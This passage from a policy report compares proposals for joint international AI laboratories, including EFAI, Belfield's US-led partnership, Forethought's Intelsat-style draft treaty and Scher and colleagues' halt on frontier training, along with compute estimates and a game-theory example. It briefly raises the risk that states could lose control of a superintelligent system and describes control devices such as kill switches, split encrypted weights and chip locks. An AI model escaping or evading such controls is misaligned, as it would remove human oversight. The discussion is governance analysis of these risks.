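| One main site | No, seven sites | No, centers in 17 countries | Computers in several countries |
| Scientists who come from all members and return home | No, it shares machines | Partly, through a network | Possible, but only seven states belong |

EFAI comes closest to CERN, mainly because governments started it as a laboratory with a research program. It differs from CERN most clearly in its private funding. A company that pays for research can press for results it can sell, and it can leave when its five-year pledge ends, just as the work becomes expensive.

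CAIRNE's list has a weakness, because it presents the features of one successful laboratory as the causes of its success. The fusion reactor ITER also has a treaty, public funding and a single main site, but it is more than a decade behind its original schedule. CLAIRE's 2018 plan would have failed two of the list's tests, because CLAIRE sought money from industry and planned to spread the work across many laboratories.

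The European Commission starts from a different diagnosis, arguing in its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025) that important sectors of the economy had only just begun to adopt AI. If that is the main problem, Europe gains more from thousands of companies and hospitals using AI than from one excellent laboratory. The spending follows this view. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones* reports €1 billion in funding calls to spread AI through industry and the public sector. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defended the gigafactories in similar terms, calling access to computing power on that scale "a strategic necessity for Europe".

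Speed is another argument for the Commission's approach, because the Commission can issue a call for bids under existing law instead of negotiating a treaty. CERN's founders needed more than two and a half years to get from their first agreement in Geneva to a treaty in force, and AI models go out of date much faster than that. But 17 months passed between von der Leyen's speech in Paris and the opening of bids, so avoiding a treaty has saved less time than one might expect. More data centers also don't settle who decides what to train in them, which is the question a joint laboratory is supposed to answer.

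### What EFAI's computing time could train

Suppose that EFAI gets the reported 100 million GPU-hours a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so this equals about 11,400 chips running nonstop. Suppose also that each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and that training uses 40 percent of that capacity. The rest goes to waiting for data and for other chips. The yearly total is then:

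100 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 operations × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^26 operations

Newer chips would raise the figure, perhaps to two or three times as much.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. EFAI could complete one training run of about that size a year and have some computing time left over.

All 11,400 chips would need more than eight months to perform 10^26 operations, while a gigafactory with 100,000 similar chips would need about a month. The estimate also assumes that the chips work as one machine. If EFAI's hours are spread over supercomputers in several countries, delays in passing data between them would make a single large run harder.

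The final training run uses only part of a frontier laboratory's computing power. Researchers first train many smaller models to choose a design and a mix of data, and some of those attempts fail. After the final run, they test the model for dangerous behavior, correct it and test it again. Serving the finished model to users takes more chips. A model's quality also depends on algorithms, and companies keep many of their best ones secret, so EFAI could use as many operations as an American company and still get a weaker model.

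The same budget is much better suited to research on new architectures. It would cover about 140 experiments a year at 10^24 operations each, the amount used to train the largest models of 2022 by Hogarth's figure. That is enough to test whether a new design works at a serious scale. If one did, EFAI would need a much larger computer to build a frontier model with it, and a gigafactory is the obvious place in Europe to look for one.

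## Could a joint laboratory replace national AGI projects? The plans and objections of 2025 and 2026

EFAI and the gigafactories would give Europe more AI of its own, but neither would lead the United States or China to give up a national AGI project. A few researchers have asked what kind of joint laboratory could do that, and what would have to happen first.

### The argument from shared control

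*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out the main argument. (The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, and the NPT is the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.) A state that alone controlled AGI could use it to weaken other countries' security, economies and governments. Other states can foresee this, and some will race to build AGI first, which gives developers a reason to cut back on testing and security. Belfield argues that a state with no chance of winning can only submit, negotiate, or threaten the leader with measures that range from sanctions and cyberattacks to military strikes.

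Shared control would remove part of the motive for racing and making threats. A president who wanted to launch a surprise attack with a jointly owned system would have to bring allies and companies into the plan. It would also be hard to hide a large training run from the project's own members.

Critics rarely dispute that rivals would fear a state with sole control of AGI, but most doubt that a joint laboratory would solve the problem. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that nobody yet knows how to give safe goals to a system much smarter than people. If so, several states could lose control of such a system as easily as one could. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a successful joint project could become powerful compared with any one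 of its members, which would give them reason to fear the project.

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill leave open whether AGI development needs to be concentrated in one project. If several regulated companies built AGI, perhaps no state would have sole control of it.

### Who would join and who would decide

Belfield proposed a partnership led by the United States. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Adrien Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) left out both the United States and China. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty that gives the United States a narrow majority. Scher and colleagues would halt frontier development first and consider a joint project only later.

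| Plan | Members | Who decides | Countries outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | The US, allied democracies and leading Western companies | The US government, after informing or consulting the others | Advanced chips only for states that pass inspection; monitoring agreements with China |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Mid-sized "bridge powers" with some AI talent and computing of their own | Founding members choose the rules | Research partnerships for some; US and Chinese projects continue |
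| Forethought | The US and eight allies as founders; others, including China, may buy in | The US holds 52 percent of votes, but major decisions need two-thirds | Access and profits for states that stop frontier training; no AI trade for the rest |
| Scher and colleagues (terms of the halt) | As many states as possible | A council that starts with the US and China | Export controls, sanctions and, if these fail, action to disrupt AI projects |

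Belfield proposes two treaties to accompany the partnership. An International AI Agency would inspect how each country regulates frontier AI, and a Secure Chips Agreement would let only countries that passed inspection buy the most advanced chips. The agreement could start with a handful of signatories, because companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the supply. Buyers could not get around it for long by stockpiling, since chips go out of date within a few years. New chips could also include a lock that blocks a training run until every party approves it.

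The partnership would not ban private frontier projects. It would have first claim, and perhaps eventually the only claim, on each new generation of chips, and would resell them after moving to the next generation. Companies could then join the partnership or work at a smaller scale. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter program, in which allies share costs and get different levels of access, while the United States comes first. That program is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

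Belfield ranked this partnership against a private project and a national one on seven qualities. The partnership came first on five, including safety and peacefulness, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are Belfield's own judgments, and the case for the partnership also assumes that compute will remain the main way to improve AI. Belfield concedes that better algorithms could make that case much weaker. They would also make MAGIC's cap on compute less effective.

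Abecassis and colleagues wrote for countries without frontier AI, which can buy it from the United States or China and become dependent, or avoid it and fall behind. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to about 79,000 H100 chips, compared with almost 1.1 million in the United States. They thought a group of countries could still approach the frontier by sharing the cost of training and concentrating on reliability, which banks and hospitals need before they can use AI widely.

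They also noted that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the two leaders. That figure makes the plan look stronger than it is, because it includes people born elsewhere who work for American companies. The partnership would also still need American chips. If it succeeded, it would become a third frontier developer, and the other two would have no less reason to race. But its members would have more bargaining power in talks about limits. EFAI has a similar purpose but much less money.

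### The Intelsat model

Hadshar and MacAskill used Intelsat, the organization that built the first global satellite communications system, as their model. Intelsat managed a technology with both commercial and strategic value, which makes it a closer match for an AGI project than CERN is. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States had just over 60 percent of the votes and was guaranteed to keep more than half. Fourteen kinds of important decision required another 12.5 percent, so Washington needed some European support. For some of these, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them permanently.

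Forethought's 2026 draft adapts this system. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's permission to train any model using more than 10^27 operations. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

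The draft also gives the allies physical means of stopping the United States from taking over. Half the computers would be outside American territory, and the leaders of all nine countries would have access to kill switches. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Washington would probably refuse to accept this rule as written, because six allies could decrypt the weights without the United States. If one government could use a kill switch alone, it could halt the project over an unrelated dispute.

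Forethought proposes that the project fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, which would make AGI arrive sooner. The hope is that a large lead would let the members slow down or stop at dangerous moments, but they would benefit only if they did so.

The treaty would last until 2045 or until five years after AGI was developed, whichever came first. Intelsat also began with a temporary agreement, and its 1973 replacement capped the American vote at 40 percent. The United States had given up some later influence in return for early control. With AGI, early control may be all that matters, because a state that had used it to gain overwhelming power would have little need to renegotiate.

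### An alliance without China

Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, because the risk of theft would be too high. But to Chinese leaders, an American-led alliance might look like an American national project with more money and a safer supply of chips. In that case, they would have at least as much reason to race as before, and the race would be between blocs rather than countries.

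Intelsat faced a rival bloc too. The Soviet Union launched a competing system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small because Soviet satellite technology lagged and most of the country's long-distance calls were domestic. China is a much stronger competitor in AI than the Soviet Union was in satellites. Finke puts its models about seven months behind American ones.

Belfield responds by proposing to combine the alliance with arms control. The partners would already need to tell one another when a training run would start, how long it would last and how much compute it would use. They could share some of this information with China, along with edited safety assessments, and perhaps admit inspectors. American export controls already restrict China's access to advanced chips, so the Secure Chips Agreement would at least offer China a way to regain it.

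This would tell China what the alliance was building, but China would still have to guess how Washington would use it. Reassuring China depends on allies being able to block American decisions, but Belfield expects the United States to have the final say. If the allies had more power, China would have less to fear from the project, but the United States would have less reason to join. Forethought's kill switches would give allies some power without a majority. Brundage was more hopeful about including China, if the early work on secure chips and data centers went well and was done openly.

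### A joint project as the way out of a halt

Scher and colleagues would include China in the agreement from the start. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, the same limit as in the 2023 MAGIC proposal, and inspectors would supervise runs above 10^22. Anyone with more than 16 H100-class chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a monitored site. Governments would also restrict research into better algorithms, and the halt might last for decades.

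Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for ending a halt on AGI development, including a globally monitored AI project, a long record of solving alignment problems, and strong controls on misuse. National AGI projects would stop before the joint laboratory opened, so it would not have to reach AGI before them. But the hardest political step, the halt itself, would come first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that as of mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to one.

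Finke compared seven ways of deciding when to relax such a treaty, assuming that the NATO countries and China had signed it. One of them, the creation of a global project, scored high on how easily everyone could tell whether it had happened, but low on precedent and on preserving national sovereignty. It is also only indirect evidence of safety, because a shared laboratory makes careful work easier but doesn't prove that anyone has solved the safety problem. If the treaty required a particular country to join the project, that country could prolong the halt for everyone by refusing.

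Finke recommends a five-year term instead. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for further development, which the members would have to agree to. If they failed to agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A country could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data center.

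### When joining beats racing

An invented example shows when two states would gain from a joint project. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to whoever controls it, and nothing to anyone after a catastrophe. The leading state has a 60 percent chance of winning a race. The race carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, while a joint project would carry an 8 percent risk.

| Choice | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
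| Race | 100 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 48 | 100 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 32 |
| Joint project, equal shares | 92 × 0.5 = 46 | 92 × 0.5 = 46 |
| Joint project, 55/45 split | 92 × 0.55 = 50.6 | 92 × 0.45 = 41.4 |

The leader would refuse equal shares, even though the two states together would have 92 instead of 80. Both would be better off with any split that gives the leader between about 52 and 65 percent, such as 55/45. If the leader's chance of winning were 90 percent, it would want at least 78 percent, which helps explain why plans meant to appeal to Washington leave it in charge.

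The result also depends on how dangerous the leader thinks a race would be. If it put the risk at 25 percent, racing would be worth only 45 to it, and equal shares would be enough. A bigger prize would make no difference, because it would raise every figure in proportion.

Allies could also make racing less attractive to the leader by reducing its chance of winning alone. Forethought suggests withholding chipmaking machines or threatening to sell them to China. If that cut the leader's chance of winning alone to 55 percent, racing would be worth 44, and the leader would accept equal shares. Belfield doubts that allies could apply much of this pressure, since those in East Asia rely on the United States for defense.

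The example leaves out cheating and distrust, and a little of either is enough to ruin the deal. If the leader thought there was a 6 percent chance that its rival would break the agreement and take everything, the expected value of joining would fall from 50.6 to 47.6, and racing would look better again. The example also assumes that each state cares only about its own gains. A government that mainly wanted to stay ahead of its rival might turn down a deal that made both richer. But most governments would consider a catastrophe far worse than zero, which strengthens the case for joining.

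### Objections and replies

When Brundage presented the idea in a lecture at Berkeley, one of the first questions was why it was controversial. He later decided that the biggest obstacle was the lack of a detailed plan that served the interests of companies and countries. Forethought's draft treaty partly answers this objection, though Forethought calls it a work in progress and expects many specifics to be wrong. The details also raise new disputes. The draft excludes Taiwan from the founders to make it easier for China to join, even though Taiwan makes chips essential to the project, while Belfield counts Taiwan among the allies.

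Brundage suggested that companies and countries could start before settling everything, by making pledges that take effect only once enough others have signed, so that nobody has to go first. They could then take turns raising their contributions, as Sastry and colleagues had proposed for states, starting at perhaps 1 percent of a company's compute.

Supporters of "red lines", or binding bans on the most dangerous kinds of AI, object that a joint laboratory is a distraction. They expect governments to fund a newcomer that trails the companies and does little for safety. For a laboratory to make a real difference, they argue, the leading companies would have to stop competing and merge, which is much less likely than a treaty. They want governments to agree first on what nobody may build, and then to create an inspectorate like the IAEA.

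Inspection would be quicker to set up than a merger of rival companies, but it would leave every national project in place and able to speed up if the treaty failed. Red lines also require a test that detects dangerous abilities in time. Scher and colleagues warn that researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will develop such abilities, so they would limit compute instead. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared non-proliferation, verification and an international monopoly on AI, and concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible.

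Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, once said that the world would eventually need a "CERN for AGI" to coordinate safety research. A laboratory for safety research would resemble the joint safety project of 2023, and Google could keep building its own frontier models. Hassabis has also called for an equivalent of the IAEA, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI at the 2026 AI summit in India. According to Finke, Hassabis and the head of Anthropic both said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they favored slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

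The worry that one body would hold too much power is harder to answer. Brundage replies that many people can share decisions about a system housed in one place. He suggested requiring wider approval for the most serious decisions and giving some of them to randomly chosen citizens with no stake in a rival project. Scher and colleagues point out that the present course is also dangerous, since it might leave between one and ten people in control of the first superintelligence. But written rules can't physically stop whoever runs the machines from breaking them, so much depends on whether devices such as split weights and kill switches would work against a government determined to get around them.

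Some critics also find the comparison with CERN too loose to guide the design of an AI laboratory. Belfield largely agrees, because particle physics has no military use comparable to AI's. A closer precedent may be the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put nuclear energy under an international authority, which the Soviet Union rejected. Brundage admits that a joint AI project could fail in the same way, but he sees two advantages over 1946: AI began in private companies instead of a weapons program, and fewer suppliers control its essential equipment. However, Belfield estimates that buying out the leading American companies would cost trillions of dollars.

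### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Neither the United States nor China has adopted any of these plans. The White House called its AI strategy of July 2025 "Winning the Race". That month China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization as a forum for governance and development, but the proposal included no plan to build AGI jointly. Both governments have shown more interest in limits on AI than in shared ownership of it. China's premier, Li Qiang, said in January 2024 that AI development needs a red line. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which the National Security Agency will set a classified threshold for dangerous cyber abilities and share it with developers.

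Forethought thinks that American leaders would be more likely to accept a joint project if they believed that AI could soon improve itself rapidly. It published its draft in case an event suddenly changes political opinion and governments need a text to work from.
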